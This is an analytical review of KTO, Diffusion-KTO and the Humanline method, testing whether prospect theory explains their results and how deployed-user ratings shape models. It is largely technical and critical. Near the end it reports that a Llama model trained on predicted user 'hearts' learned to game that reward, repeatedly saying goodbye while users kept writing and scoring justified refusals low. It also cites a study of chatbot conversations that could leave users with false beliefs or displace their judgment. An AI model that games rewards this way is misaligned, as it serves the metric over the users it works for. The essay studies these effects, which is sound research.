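The same experiments bear on membership in the human-aware family. ORPO, a loss with no reference model, scored higher than DPO on BBH (47.5 to 44.1) but lower on GSM8K (36.5 to 40.0). The memory-saving version of KTO, which also does without a stored reference model, beat DPO on both, scoring 51.6 on BBH and 47.5 on GSM8K. However, small changes to the weight on good answers lowered its scores by several points.

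Ethayarajh and colleagues also varied $\beta$, which they interpret as the degree of risk aversion. Lowering it from 0.1 to 0.01 left the GSM8K score almost unchanged at 54.0 and reduced the BBH score to 49.8. Raising it to 0.5 reduced the GSM8K score to 45.0 but the BBH score only to 51.8.

Their recommended $\beta$ for newer models ranges from 0.05 for a finetuned Llama-3 8B to 0.5 for Qwen2.5 3B Instruct. These settings are all for UltraFeedback, so the labels came from the same source. If $\beta$ measured how cautious the judges were, it shouldn't change tenfold with the model being trained. A nat may well stand for a different amount of quality in each model, which could explain the change. But then $\beta$ is partly a conversion rate, and we can't infer anyone's attitude to risk from it.

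### More weight on bad answers

Loss aversion is the easiest part of prospect theory to add to KTO, because its loss function already has separate weights for desirable and undesirable answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues kept $\lambda_U$, the weight on undesirable answers, at 1 and varied $\lambda_D$, the weight on desirable ones. UltraFeedback supplied equal numbers of each, so the ratio of the weights acts as a loss-aversion coefficient.

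| $\lambda_D$ | Loss aversion, $\lambda_U/\lambda_D$ | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.00 | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| 0.75 | 1.33 | 52.0 | 50.6 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| 1.33 | 0.75 | 52.0 | 45.4 |
| 2.00 | 0.50 | 43.0 | 45.3 |

Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 median loss-aversion coefficient of 2.25 would require a $\lambda_D$ of 0.44. The nearest setting in the table, 0.50, cut the BBH score from 52.6 to 30.5, well below the model's 46.3 before KTO. Using their coefficient in this experiment would probably have made the model worse at reasoning than it was without KTO.

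Treating the two labels equally worked best here. Gain-seeking weights did worse than loss-averse ones in both comparisons. Doubling the weight on good answers lowered the GSM8K score more than halving it did, and a mild loss aversion of 1.33 did better on BBH than the opposite setting of 0.75.

The paper's general advice nevertheless favours gains: it recommends giving good answers between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of bad ones, a slightly wider range than the one in Hugging Face's manual. The reason for favouring gains comes from other data. When Ethayarajh and colleagues made one label scarce in the three preference datasets from their first comparison, a ratio of 4 to 3 in favour of good answers worked best, whichever label was scarce. When they did the same with UltraFeedback, equal weight worked best.

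They suggest that sensitivity to gains works better because success on most benchmarks depends more on producing good outputs than on avoiding bad ones. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* similarly found that removing good examples from the training data hurt the model much more than removing bad ones, even though the weights compensated for the imbalance. This difference may have nothing to do with how readers feel, since a good answer shows the model something to write, while a bad answer rules out only one of countless things to avoid.

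Ethayarajh and colleagues make an exception for tasks where the worst outcomes matter most, such as preventing toxic text, but they report no experiment on it. Giving bad answers more weight could make sense for such tasks even if readers weighed gains and losses equally, because the harm from toxic text is itself a reason to do so.

Changing the label weights can also have a similar effect to changing the attitude to losses. *From Baselines to Preferences* (2026), which tests DPO, ORPO and KTO on classifying mental health text, warns that such methods can be highly sensitive to class balance. It therefore treats gains from rebalancing the data separately from gains due to tuning the method.

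How much, then, does the sweep count against loss aversion in *people*? Less than the drop to 30.5 suggests, for two reasons.

KTO's weights depend on whether an answer is labeled good or bad, not on whether its reward is above or below the reference point, so the sweep never tested loss aversion as prospect theory defines it. Ethayarajh and colleagues justify this by assuming that all good answers will have positive rewards and all bad ones negative rewards by the end of training. They admit this may not hold during training, and suggest that future work give a good answer more weight while its reward is below the reference point.

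The other reason is that the scoring doesn't reward a model for sparing its readers bad experiences. GSM8K gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, however wrong it is. A win rate likewise records which answer is better, but not by how much.

For example, suppose model A beats a reader's expectations by 2 units on 60% of prompts and falls short by 2 on the rest. Model B beats them by 1 unit on 55% of prompts and falls short by 1 on the rest. A has the higher win rate, and it is also better for a reader who weighs gains and losses equally, averaging 0.4 against B's 0.1. But B is better for a reader with a loss aversion of 2.25 and an otherwise linear value function, averaging −0.46 against A's −0.60. A developer who tuned $\lambda_U$ on win rates would choose A for both readers.

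In a fair test, researchers would first measure each person's loss aversion for text, then have everyone use models trained with different weights. If the more loss-averse people preferred the model with the higher $\lambda_U$ and the others didn't, training results would be evidence about how readers judge text. Nobody appears to have run this test.

### What the human judges compared

One experiment in the KTO paper used human judges. Ethayarajh and colleagues drew 256 multi-turn prompts from the OpenAssistant test set and generated replies with two versions of Mistral 7B, one trained with DPO and the other with KTO. Workers at an annotation company chose between each reply and the dataset's own reply. They skipped questions that needed special expertise, such as coding, which left 214 comparisons for each model.

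KTO's lead over DPO, 72.9% to 62.1%, is statistically significant, but the sample is small, so the 95% interval for the gap is wide, from about 2 to 20 percentage points. GPT-4's judgments showed no significant difference between the two methods.

This is good evidence that people liked the KTO model's replies more. It doesn't show which part of KTO caused that preference, because the two losses differ in their curves, their reference points and whether they need pairs. The judges never saw replies from the versions that isolate the value function, which use a concave curve, a straight line or unequal weights.

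### Three utility functions for images

The most direct comparison of different attitudes to risk comes from image generation. Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, adapted KTO to Stable Diffusion v1-5, a model that makes a picture by removing noise in many small steps. Their method, Diffusion-KTO, applies the value function to single steps. They say it is unclear which assumptions about human behaviour carry over beyond the reference point, so they tried three curves:

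- $\log\sigma(x)$, which is concave and which they name loss-averse.
- $-\log\sigma(-x)$, which is convex and which they name risk-seeking.
- $\sigma(x)$, KTO's sigmoid, which they name the Kahneman-Tversky model.

The label "loss-averse" could mislead, because a curve that is concave everywhere is closer to what economists call risk aversion. Li and colleagues didn't test the kinked function with a coefficient above one, so a poor result for their curve isn't evidence against Tversky and Kahneman's loss aversion.

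The first experiment used a toy problem in which the "images" were points on a plane. Good points clustered around one centre and bad points around another just below it. A small model trained with the concave value function moved so far from the bad cluster that it overshot the good one. Training with the convex function gave results much like ordinary finetuning on good points, and the model still produced some bad ones. The sigmoid's results fell between those of the other two functions.

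The sigmoid also did best on real images, as measured by PickScore, a score from a model trained to predict which pictures people prefer. Li and colleagues show this result only as a chart, whose scale runs from 21.0 to 21.4. For comparison, full training with the sigmoid raised the average score from 20.4 to 20.9 on another set of prompts.

Their explanation concerns how the model trains rather than what people prefer. Like Ethayarajh and colleagues, they say the sigmoid's flat ends make it more robust to noisy and contradictory preferences. They regard the choice of utility function as an open question.

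Other settings in the same paper fit badly with a psychological reading. About a quarter of the training images counted as desirable, but training worked best when 80% of the images in each batch came from that quarter. This gives desirable images four times the total weight of undesirable ones, which is the opposite of loss aversion and far outside the range recommended for text. The best $\beta$ was 5,000, against KTO's usual 0.1. If $\beta$ measured human risk aversion, people would be 50,000 times more risk-averse about images than about text, which is implausible. The value is presumably so large because a single denoising step changes the log-probabilities so little.

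Li and colleagues asked people to judge pictures and collected 300 responses on 100 prompts. The judges preferred Diffusion-KTO's pictures to the original model's 75% of the time, and to a DPO-trained model's 69% of the time. As in the KTO paper, though, people compared complete methods, and the comparison of value functions relied only on the automatic scorer.

### Where KTO's advantage holds

KTO's clearest advantage is still that it can learn from verdicts on single answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues also showed that it works with very imbalanced data. They discarded 90% of the good answers, raised $\lambda_D$ to compensate, and still got a better Llama-7B than DPO produced from the full set.

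Another test kept only one answer per prompt from OpenAssistant, which removed 72% of the training data. GPT-4 preferred the KTO model's replies to the dataset's 63.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for DPO trained on all the pairs. The margins of error overlap, but KTO matched DPO with much less data.

KTO also depended less on supervised finetuning beforehand. Without it, DPO-trained models rambled and invented whole conversations, while KTO-trained models kept their answers at about the usual length. For the larger Llama models, KTO alone did as well as finetuning followed by KTO. With finetuning first, KTO and DPO performed similarly at most sizes, and on the Pythia models they did not differ significantly. Some of KTO's lead over DPO therefore comes from running DPO without the finetuning it needs to work well.

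There are few later comparisons, and most come from papers that promote another method, such as those by Jung and colleagues and by Haldar and colleagues. KTO did badly in a recent one on personal writing. In *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models to write like particular users, on tasks such as headlines, reviews and abstracts. They treated the user's own past texts as good examples and other people's texts as bad ones, then measured how many words and phrases the model's output shared with what the user wrote. With Mistral-7B, KTO trailed Binary Classifier Optimization on all ten scores, and it trailed plain finetuning on the user's texts on nine of them. On headlines and scholarly titles, it scored below the model that training started from.

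The "bad" examples in this test were competent texts by somebody else, and much of what makes a good headline is the same for everyone. Ma and colleagues argue that penalising such texts teaches the model to avoid things the user would also have written. KTO's resistance to randomly flipped labels helps little here, because the mistake is systematic. Ma and colleagues' own method corrects for the overlap and got the best result on nine of the ten scores.

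KTO has done better in mathematics. *Step-KTO* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applied the loss to both the final answer and each step of the reasoning. A program checked the answers, and a language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, graded the steps. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 53.4% to 63.2%. No human reaction enters the labels or the score, although Lin and colleagues describe the value function as emphasising "human-like risk and loss aversion".

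The later results support using KTO when feedback comes as single labels, when good and bad labels are very unequal in number, or when a developer wants to skip finetuning. They don't support the claim that KTO generally outperforms other losses that can use the same feedback. The comparison with those losses matters more for choosing a method today than KTO's 2024 lead over DPO.

### Labels and judges that stand in for readers

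The labels would be a problem even for an experiment that varied only the value function's curve and found a large, repeatable improvement. The value function is supposed to act on gains and losses as a reader feels them, but most of the data in these experiments began as preference pairs, which researchers split by marking every winner desirable and every loser undesirable. Ethayarajh and colleagues call this a naive assumption. The loser may be an excellent answer paired with a slightly better one, and the winner may be only the better of two bad answers.

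*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* gives a rough idea of how often this happens. In its experiments, GPT-4o mini compared answers from the language model LLaDA-8B-Instruct with the labelled answers in two test sets, counting a tie as half a win. The "undesirable" answers won 47.3% of the time on one set and 40.0% on the other, which was drawn from UltraFeedback.

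KTO's reference point is meant to represent the model's typical answer. According to this judge, a large share of the answers labelled as losses were better than what the model would have written at the start of training, so they were gains relative to that point. They were labelled as losses because each was compared with a different answer, not with the model's own. A loss function that handles such labels well may be good at coping with labels that don't match quality, which is different from modelling a reader's reference point.

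The labeling rule can also change the result. Li and colleagues could label an image desirable only if it won every comparison, or if it won at least one. The looser rule produced a better model, even though people's judgments of the images were the same under both rules.

KTO's lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 (12.5 to 7.8) also involves no human judgments, because UltraFeedback's training labels are synthetic and GPT-4 Turbo picks the winners. A curve that does well there could suit how language models judge text, which can differ from how people do, as the previous section described. Even on the OpenAssistant replies, GPT-4 disagreed with about a third of the individual human verdicts.

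Using several model judges doesn't show whether a person reading the same answers would have felt a gain or a loss. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini gave the LLaDA model trained with KTO's loss nearly the same overall win rates, 65.9% and 63.8% on one test set and about 62% each on the other. Their agreement on individual comparisons was moderate, at 0.56 and 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. These results make the win rates less likely to be a quirk of one judge, although both judges come from the same company.

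## Probability weighting and the Humanline method

Ethayarajh and colleagues left probability weighting out of KTO. In September 2025, Liu and colleagues brought it back to explain why online training usually produces better models than offline training.

In offline training, the developer collects answers and verdicts once and trains on that fixed set. In online training, the policy keeps generating new answers, and a reward model or a checking program scores them. DPO and KTO began as offline methods. PPO and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) are online methods. GRPO is a simpler variant of PPO that scores each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt. Developers want to know why online training works better and whether they can get the same benefit with less compute.

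Liu and colleagues' explanation is that people have a distorted picture of what a model can produce, and that online training happens to match this picture better.

### Weights in place of probabilities

The weighting function takes the chance $a$ of doing at least as well as some outcome and returns the chance a person acts on:

$$\Omega(a) = \frac{a^{\gamma}}{\big(a^{\gamma} + (1-a)^{\gamma}\big)^{1/\gamma}}$$

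If $\gamma$ is 1, $\Omega$ leaves probabilities unchanged. Tversky and Kahneman's median estimate of $\gamma$ in 1992 was 0.61 for gains. The weight of a gain is $\Omega$ applied to the probability of getting that gain or better, minus $\Omega$ applied to the probability of getting something strictly better.

Suppose a gamble has a 20% chance of paying $100, a 60% chance of paying $50, and a 20% chance of losing $100. The chance of winning at least $100 is 0.2, which the function raises to 0.261. The chance of winning at least $50 is 0.8, which it lowers to 0.607. The $100 prize therefore gets a weight of about 0.26, and the $50 prize gets $0.607 - 0.261$, or about 0.35. For losses, the calculation starts from the worst outcome and uses the 1992 parameter of 0.69, so the $100 loss also gets a weight of about 0.26.

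These weights can reverse a decision. Under the 1992 value function, the gamble is worth about 4.4 with the true probabilities, so a person should take it, but about −7.4 with the weights, so they should refuse it.

The 1979 version of the theory distorted each probability separately. The later version ranks the outcomes and distorts cumulative probabilities. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) explains that this preserves first-order stochastic dominance, which rules out preferring a plainly worse gamble. If people distorted each probability separately by the formula above, a 10% chance of $100 would have a weight of 0.19, but ten 1% chances of slightly smaller prizes would have a combined weight of 0.55. The ranking matters even more for text, because a model spreads its probability over a huge number of possible answers.

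*On Human-Aligned Risk Minimization*, a 2019 NeurIPS paper, had already used the theory to build measures of risk for training machine-learning models.

### Why online data might match perception

Suppose we know a reader's value function $v$ and want the average value that the reader attaches to a model's answers. According to prospect theory, the average should use the reader's weights $\omega$ instead of the model's probabilities. If we sample the answers from some other distribution $Q$, the estimate will be off, and Proposition 3.4 in the Humanline paper limits the error:

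$$|u(\omega) - u(Q)| \le \|v\|_\infty \sqrt{2\,D_{\text{KL}}(\omega\,\|\,Q)}$$

Here $u$ is the average value and $\|v\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute value of $v$. If $v$ stays between −1 and 1 and the divergence is 0.02 nats, the error is at most 0.2. Sampling answers from a distribution close to the one readers perceive is therefore enough to estimate human utility well.

The inequality is standard, but prospect theory doesn't quite meet its conditions. The value function must be bounded, and the 1992 power function isn't, though KTO's sigmoid is. The weights must also add up to 1, but in the gamble above they add up to less than 0.9. Rescaling the weights solves the second problem but produces a slightly different theory of how people make decisions.

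Liu and colleagues then argue that samples from the current policy come closer to $\omega$ than old data do. Readers perceive a distorted version of what the policy can write now, so the policy's own answers will roughly match that version. Implied rewards will be too low on average for answers from a weaker model and too high for answers from a stronger one.

The paper's abstract describes this step as proved, but the proofs cover only the inequality and two later results about sampling. The comparison of online with offline data rests on an informal argument and a diagram, and it isn't true in general. Suppose a policy's answers are good 20% of the time, middling 60% and bad 20%, and readers distort these probabilities as they would the gamble's. After rescaling, readers perceive about 30%, 40% and 30%. This perceived distribution diverges from the policy's own by 0.08 nats, but from a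 fixed dataset with equal shares of good, middling and bad answers by only 0.01, so the fixed dataset is the better match here.

Liu and colleagues accept that plain online data are not ideal, because they reflect what the model produces rather than what people believe it produces. But their own experiments did not use plain online data. For each prompt, the policy generated eight answers, and training on human-style preferences used only the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. On average, the best of eight beats 89% of the policy's answers and the worst beats 11%. This selection exaggerates the extremes far more than the 1992 weights do.

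### Clipping as distorted sampling

If perception is what matters, a developer could take answers from anywhere and filter them until they match it. Rejection sampling is the usual tool. It draws candidates from one distribution and keeps each with a probability chosen so that the survivors follow another distribution. Proposition 4.1 gives a rule for doing this one token at a time, rejecting a token $y_t$ if

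$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})} < M B$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text before the token, $M$ is an upper limit on the ratio and $B$ is a random number between 0 and 1. $B$ follows a Beta distribution with parameters $\gamma$ and 1, so this is where human perception enters the rule.

To derive it, Liu and colleagues approximate the weight of a whole answer with probability $p$ by $p^\gamma$, which splits into a product over tokens. The approximation works for an answer so good that the policy almost never writes a better one. They assume that this holds for the answers that matter, because nearly all possible outputs are nonsense. But the formula depends on the probability of those outputs, not their number, and a trained model rarely writes nonsense. For most of the answers it does write, it has a substantial chance of writing a better one.

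The approximation's error can be large. For an answer that has a one-in-a-million probability and is better than 80% of what the policy writes, the exact formula with $\gamma$ at 0.61 gives a weight of 0.63 in a million, while the approximation gives 219 in a million. If the policy had a million equally likely answers, the approximate weights would add up to about 219 instead of 1, a fault that the 1992 version of prospect theory removed.

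The approximation also drops the ranking, so an answer's weight depends only on how likely it is. A dull answer gets the same boost as an equally unlikely brilliant one. Raising token probabilities to a power below one and rescaling them is the same as raising the model's temperature, an ordinary way to make its output more varied.

Another problem is that the derivation raises both models' probabilities to the power $\gamma$, although the candidate tokens are drawn from the reference model's ordinary probabilities. The accepted tokens therefore follow a blend of the two models, $\pi_\theta^{\gamma}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1-\gamma}$. Suppose both models give one token 80% and another 20%. The perceived shares should be about 70% and 30%, but the rule accepts both tokens equally often and so leaves them at 80% and 20%.

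Theorem 4.3 shows that clipping in PPO is a limiting case of a more general sampling rule. Liu and colleagues get this rule by adding a second test, which rejects tokens whose ratio is too high, and letting the Beta distributions have any parameters. As those parameters grow towards infinity, $B$ settles at its mean. The two tests then become fixed limits, and only tokens with ratios between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$ affect the update. The clipped term in PPO and GRPO also has no gradient outside that range.

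The theorem is correct, but it doesn't show that clipping reproduces the way people distort probabilities, because the limit requires parameters outside the range that describes people. In Proposition 4.1, $B$'s first parameter is at most 1 and its second is exactly 1. With $\gamma$ at 0.61, $B$ has a mean of 0.38 and a standard deviation of 0.30. To approach a lower limit of 0.8 when $M$ is 2, the parameters might be 400 and 600, giving a standard deviation of 0.015. The theorem also holds for any band, and no measurement of human perception determines which band to use. Like the proof that PPO-Clip is a human-aware loss, the theorem works because the definition is flexible.

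### A curve borrowed from money

Even a flawless derivation would need to start from the right probability weighting curve. Liu and colleagues assume that people distort the probabilities of text as they do those of monetary outcomes, because nobody could measure perceived probabilities over a model's whole vocabulary.

The behaviour behind the curve is well established for money. People take risks for unlikely gains and pay to avoid unlikely losses, and dozens and possibly hundreds of studies have replicated this, according to Data Colada, a blog about research methods. But the explanation for it is disputed. In a 2024 paper in the *American Economic Review*, the economist Ryan Oprea attributed the pattern to complexity, meaning the difficulty of valuing something described in separate pieces. Banki and colleagues criticised the paper in 2025, partly because they thought many participants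 had been confused. Oprea replied that his critics had substantially overestimated the confusion.

The dispute matters here because a person reading a chatbot's answer has no list of prizes and odds to work through. If complexity causes the distortion, the distortion may not occur when people read.

Users also learn what a model can do from experience, which may have the opposite effect. In 2004, Ralph Hertwig and colleagues found that people who learned a gamble's odds by sampling its outcomes chose as if rare outcomes had *less* weight than their probabilities justified. A regular user of a chatbot may likewise give too little weight to its rare but serious failures.

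Researchers could test this without measuring a whole vocabulary. They could show readers fifty answers from one model, with serious errors in a known share of them, and then offer them bets on whether the next answer will contain a serious error.

### The two changes in Humanline

Humanline is simple, and a developer can add it to DPO, KTO, GRPO or most other losses that use a reference model by making two changes.

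The first is syncing. Every $k$ steps, the developer copies the policy's parameters into the reference model, after computing the gradient but before updating the policy. This leaves the reference model one update behind the policy. With $k=1$, an answer's implied reward measures how much the latest update changed the answer's probability, rather than how much it has changed since training began. Liu and colleagues reason that people's standard for judging a model changes as the model changes.

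The second is clipping, which limits each token's probability ratio to a fixed band before it enters the loss. The band that worked best for following instructions was 0.22 to 4.48, or −1.5 to 1.5 nats on a log scale. Suppose the tokens of a short answer have log ratios of 0.2, −0.1 and 2.3, which add up to 2.4. Clipping lowers the last one to 1.5 and the total to 1.6. The clipped token also no longer affects the update. GRPO clips again inside its loss.

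Liu and colleagues chose Humanline's clipping limits because they produced good models. The method allows uneven limits, but the best ones were symmetric in nats. *AI Works Better When It's a Little Bit Human*, a Chicago Booth magazine article on the research, describes the limits as uneven, to mimic the way people overweight some probabilities and underweight others. The human parameter $\gamma$ appears in neither of Humanline's two changes.

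### What the experiments found

The main experiment trained Llama3-8B-Instruct to follow instructions. The offline answers came from a copy of the model without this training. For the online runs, the policy wrote new answers to the same kind of prompts, and the same reward model scored both sets. GPT-4.1 then compared each trained model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. The table gives win rates in percent, statistically corrected for length because model judges tend to favour long answers.

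| Loss | Offline | Offline with Humanline | Online | Online with Humanline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 17.4 | 22.2 | 22.5 | 22.8 |
| DPO | 18.1 | 24.8 | 25.0 | 26.8 |
| GRPO | 15.5 | 25.2 | 25.1 | 26.1 |

Models trained online had 1.3 to 1.6 times the win rate of those trained offline, and Humanline closed the gap without any new data. Its improvement over plain offline training was statistically significant for all three losses. With GRPO, Humanline on offline data took less than a sixth as long as online training, but about twice as long as plain offline training.

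The correction for length makes a large difference for KTO. Without it, Humanline raised KTO's win rate only from 14.1% to 14.7%, while online KTO reached 19.5%. The Humanline model's answers were about a fifth shorter than the online model's, so much of Humanline's measured gain for KTO depends on how well the correction works. DPO and GRPO improved clearly with or without the correction.

Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics with GRPO, using rewards mostly for correct answers. They compared fresh sampling at every step with sampling 64 times as much every 64 steps. Ordinary GRPO did significantly worse with the less frequent sampling. With Humanline, the model sampled less often caught up with the fully online model within 1,000 steps, and after 1,600 steps both solved 59.3% of the problems in MATH500.

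Whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct doesn't depend on how anyone perceives probability. Liu and colleagues suggest that perceptual biases may still help because the model reasons in language, which is a human abstraction. A simpler explanation is that Humanline makes training on older data more stable, whatever the task. The mathematics runs also needed less frequent syncing. Syncing at every step made the rewards collapse, and the gap closed only with $k$ between 12 and 24.

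Most of the improvement in following instructions came from syncing. Without it, the model did as badly as one given ordinary offline training. Clipping was still necessary to match online training, but its exact limits mattered little. Across five sets of limits, DPO's win rate stayed between 22.6% and 24.8%, with standard errors of about 1.3 points.

Clipping contributed less to the improvement than syncing did, which weakens the case for probability weighting, because Theorem 4.3 connects the weighting function to clipping. The argument for syncing concerns the standard people judge by, which is closer to prospect theory's reference point than to probability weighting.

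Syncing may also help for a reason unrelated to people. It keeps implied rewards small, so KTO's loss doesn't saturate. With the $\beta$ of 0.25 used in these runs, the slope of KTO's curve would still be 98% of its maximum if the latest update changed an answer's log-probability by 1 nat relative to the reference point.

Humanline doesn't work equally well on all offline data. Before training, Liu and colleagues sorted the answers by their average log-probability per token under the reference model. The lowest quarter ranged from −1.03 to −0.36, or a typical token probability of 36% to 70%. Training on that quarter gave significantly worse results than training on the rest.

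The source of the answers mattered for a larger model too. Gemma2-27B-Instruct reached a corrected win rate of 67.5% when trained with Humanline DPO on answers from Gemma2-9B-Instruct, about level with the 66.5% from online training. It reached only 56.3% when trained on answers from Llama3-8B-Instruct.

No people took part in any of these experiments. A reward model or a program scored the training answers, and GPT-4.1 judged the instruction-following results. The results show that Humanline can improve training, but they can't show that it matches human perception. A closer test would use the random sampling rule and compare $\gamma$ at 0.61 with $\gamma$ at 1, which removes the distortion, but the paper doesn't report one.

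### Ordinary explanations of the gap

PPO's clipping was originally a way to stabilise training. A developer who trains on data from an older policy is estimating how the new policy would do from what the old one did, and the estimate gets worse as the two diverge. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) gives a bound on the error:

$$|J(\pi) - \mathcal{L}_\mu(\pi)| \le A_{\max}\,T^2\,\bar\kappa$$

$J(\pi)$ is the new policy's true average reward, and $\mathcal{L}_\mu(\pi)$ is the estimate based on data from the older policy $\mu$. $A_{\max}$ limits the size of the advantages, $T$ is the number of steps in a response, and $\bar\kappa$ is the largest KL divergence between the policies at each step, averaged over the response. With $A_{\max}=1$, 200 steps and a $\bar\kappa$ of one millionth, the error is at most 0.04. Doubling the number of steps raises this bound to 0.16. Developers therefore keep the policy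 within a trust region, a zone around the older policy where the estimate is reliable. *COPC* (2026) treats the token ratio as a measure of mismatch between the policy in training and the one that produced the data.

This account explains clipping in PPO without any psychology, but it fits Humanline less well. With offline data, Humanline's ratio compares the policy with its own recent past, not with the model that wrote the answers, so it can keep each update small but can't measure how stale the data are. Liu and colleagues tried a related scheme that syncs the reference model *after* the update, as in earlier trust-region work. It did much worse than Humanline, even at the best syncing interval they found. Regular syncing therefore isn't enough by itself, although nothing about human perception explains why the order should matter.

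Another explanation is coverage, or how well the training answers represent the ones the ideal policy would give. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) show in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* how online DPO can improve its own coverage. Each round of training moves the policy closer to the target, so the next round's answers are more informative. Under the Bradley-Terry model and a simplified class of policies, they prove that the data needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ grow with $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ for online DPO, but with $1/\varepsilon^2$ for any method limited to comparisons of the starting policy's answers. For an error of 0.01, those factors are 4.6 and 10,000.

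Humanline's two changes closed the gap on the benchmark without changing the offline data. This suggests that part of the gap comes from how offline losses use their data, and not only from the data's coverage. The proof by Kim and colleagues doesn't rule out this result, because it concerns the worst case and has little bearing on one benchmark after training on 10,000 preference pairs.

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) had also found no simple explanation for the gap. The experiments used the same loss for both kinds of training and compared policies that had drifted equally far from the starting model. Online training did better on four datasets, even though its reward signal came from the same preference data. Neither the diversity nor the quality of the offline answers convincingly explained the difference,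 and larger models didn't remove it. Policies trained offline were better at telling good answers from bad but worse at writing good ones.

Offline data did help when it was close to what the starting policy would write. This is consistent with Humanline's failure on improbable answers, and explaining it requires no theory of perception. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) adds that data from the current policy can reveal ranking errors that fixed comparisons hide. For example, if a model develops a new flaw during training, an old dataset may have no answers that contain it.

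Liu and colleagues present their theory as complementary to such explanations, which is reasonable because several causes could contribute to the gap. But their perceptual account depends on a curve that nobody has measured for text, whereas researchers can measure the quantities used in the ordinary explanations in the models.

### Replies and later use

Liu and colleagues published the paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. So far, no one appears to have independently replicated the work or published a reply to its theory.

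Liu and colleagues' central assumption is that prospect theory applies to generative modeling, though they write that "there is no guarantee that it naturally extends" to that setting. They accept this uncertainty because their main goal is to improve training. They also ask whether $\gamma$ should differ from person to person. Ethayarajh was more definite, telling Chicago Booth that "the shape of the distortion is consistent across humans". That could be true even if $\gamma$ varies, provided most people's curves bend the same way but by different amounts, though the evidence for a common shape comes from gambles.

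In the same article, Ethayarajh points to GLM-5, a Chinese coding model, as a recent case of combining online training with Humanline. *GLM-5* (2026), the model's technical report, describes a similar method. Its developers trained on answers from slightly older versions of the model and ignored any token whose ratio fell outside a set band. But they describe the band as a trust region that prevents instability, compare it with an earlier method named IcePop, and don't cite Humanline. Their ratio also has a different denominator, the token's probability when the model generated it. GLM-5 is therefore evidence that filtering tokens by their ratios is useful at scale, though its developers don't mention human perception when they explain why.

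## Feedback from deployed systems, and whether a loss should copy human bias

KTO was meant for the ratings that products collect from their users, but nearly all the training results so far come from annotators' comparisons, synthetic labels or programs that check answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues wrote that judging human-aware losses would also require deploying the trained models. No published study appears to have compared KTO with other losses on live users. However, several companies have described their users' ratings, and those descriptions give a fair idea of what a model would learn from them.

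### Who gives ratings

Users rarely rate replies. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied the logs of a coding assistant that Google's developers use. Over nine weeks, 372 developers sent it about 36,000 messages and rated about 200 of the replies, or 0.6%. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, report that users of Meta's chatbot mark about 0.1% of replies with a heart.

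A popular product can still collect plenty of ratings at that rate. Han and colleagues built a training set with 100,000 hearts. The harder problem is that the hearts cluster in conversations involving companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often give one as they say goodbye. The training set also counted every reply without a heart as a negative example, although a user who presses nothing may be satisfied.

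Complaints are also more common than praise. Nam and colleagues used a language model to detect the mood of each message that followed a reply, and found that about 7% of all messages were negative and 1% were positive. They suggest this is because developers have to complain about broken code to get it fixed, but can carry on without comment when the code works. The ratio may therefore reflect how useful it is to complain. It needn't match how strongly people feel, so it isn't clear evidence of loss aversion.

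Users' later behavior is better evidence of how much a bad answer matters to them. Han and colleagues compared ratings on a user's first day with whether that person was still using the chatbot one to two weeks later. A rise of 10 percentage points in the thumbs-up ratio was associated with 5% higher odds of staying, and the same rise in the thumbs-down ratio with 7% lower odds. On a logarithmic scale, the thumbs-down association is about 1.5 times as strong as the thumbs-up one. But the same rise for hearts was associated with 8% higher odds, a slightly stronger association than for thumbs-down. Whether losses appear to weigh more than gains therefore depends on which button counts as a gain. These are also correlations across users, and someone who gives hearts on the first day may have been likely to stay anyway.

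### What the ratings reward

Han and colleagues then used the hearts to train a reward model that predicted whether a reply would get one. They combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety to train a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, using a different algorithm from KTO. Real users tried three versions, which received at least a million prompts each.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
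|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase means about 1,280 hearts per million replies instead of 1,000. The replies became more cheerful. The model also learned to end conversations, because messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. With the highest weight, it sometimes said goodbye turn after turn while the user kept writing. The reward model also tended to give justified refusals low scores, since people rarely heart refusals.

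Written reactions have similar problems. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, analysed two public collections of conversations, WildChat and LMSYS. Praise was rare, and the requests that led to it were slightly more toxic than requests in general. Some users praised a model for answering something it should have refused. These examples are more convincing than the averages, because the difference is small and the automatic labeller chose correctly between praise, complaint and neither on only 55% of messages in the harder of two tests. Liu, Zhang and Choi also report that raising the probability of praised replies and lowering that of criticised ones can make a model worse. Using the content of a complaint, such as a request to label the y-axis of a chart, helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

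The largest study of ratings, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), used a language model to classify over 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from late 2024 to late 2025. The researchers looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, replace their moral judgments, or lead them to act against their own values. In one pattern, users asked for the exact wording of every message to a romantic partner and apparently sent what Claude wrote.

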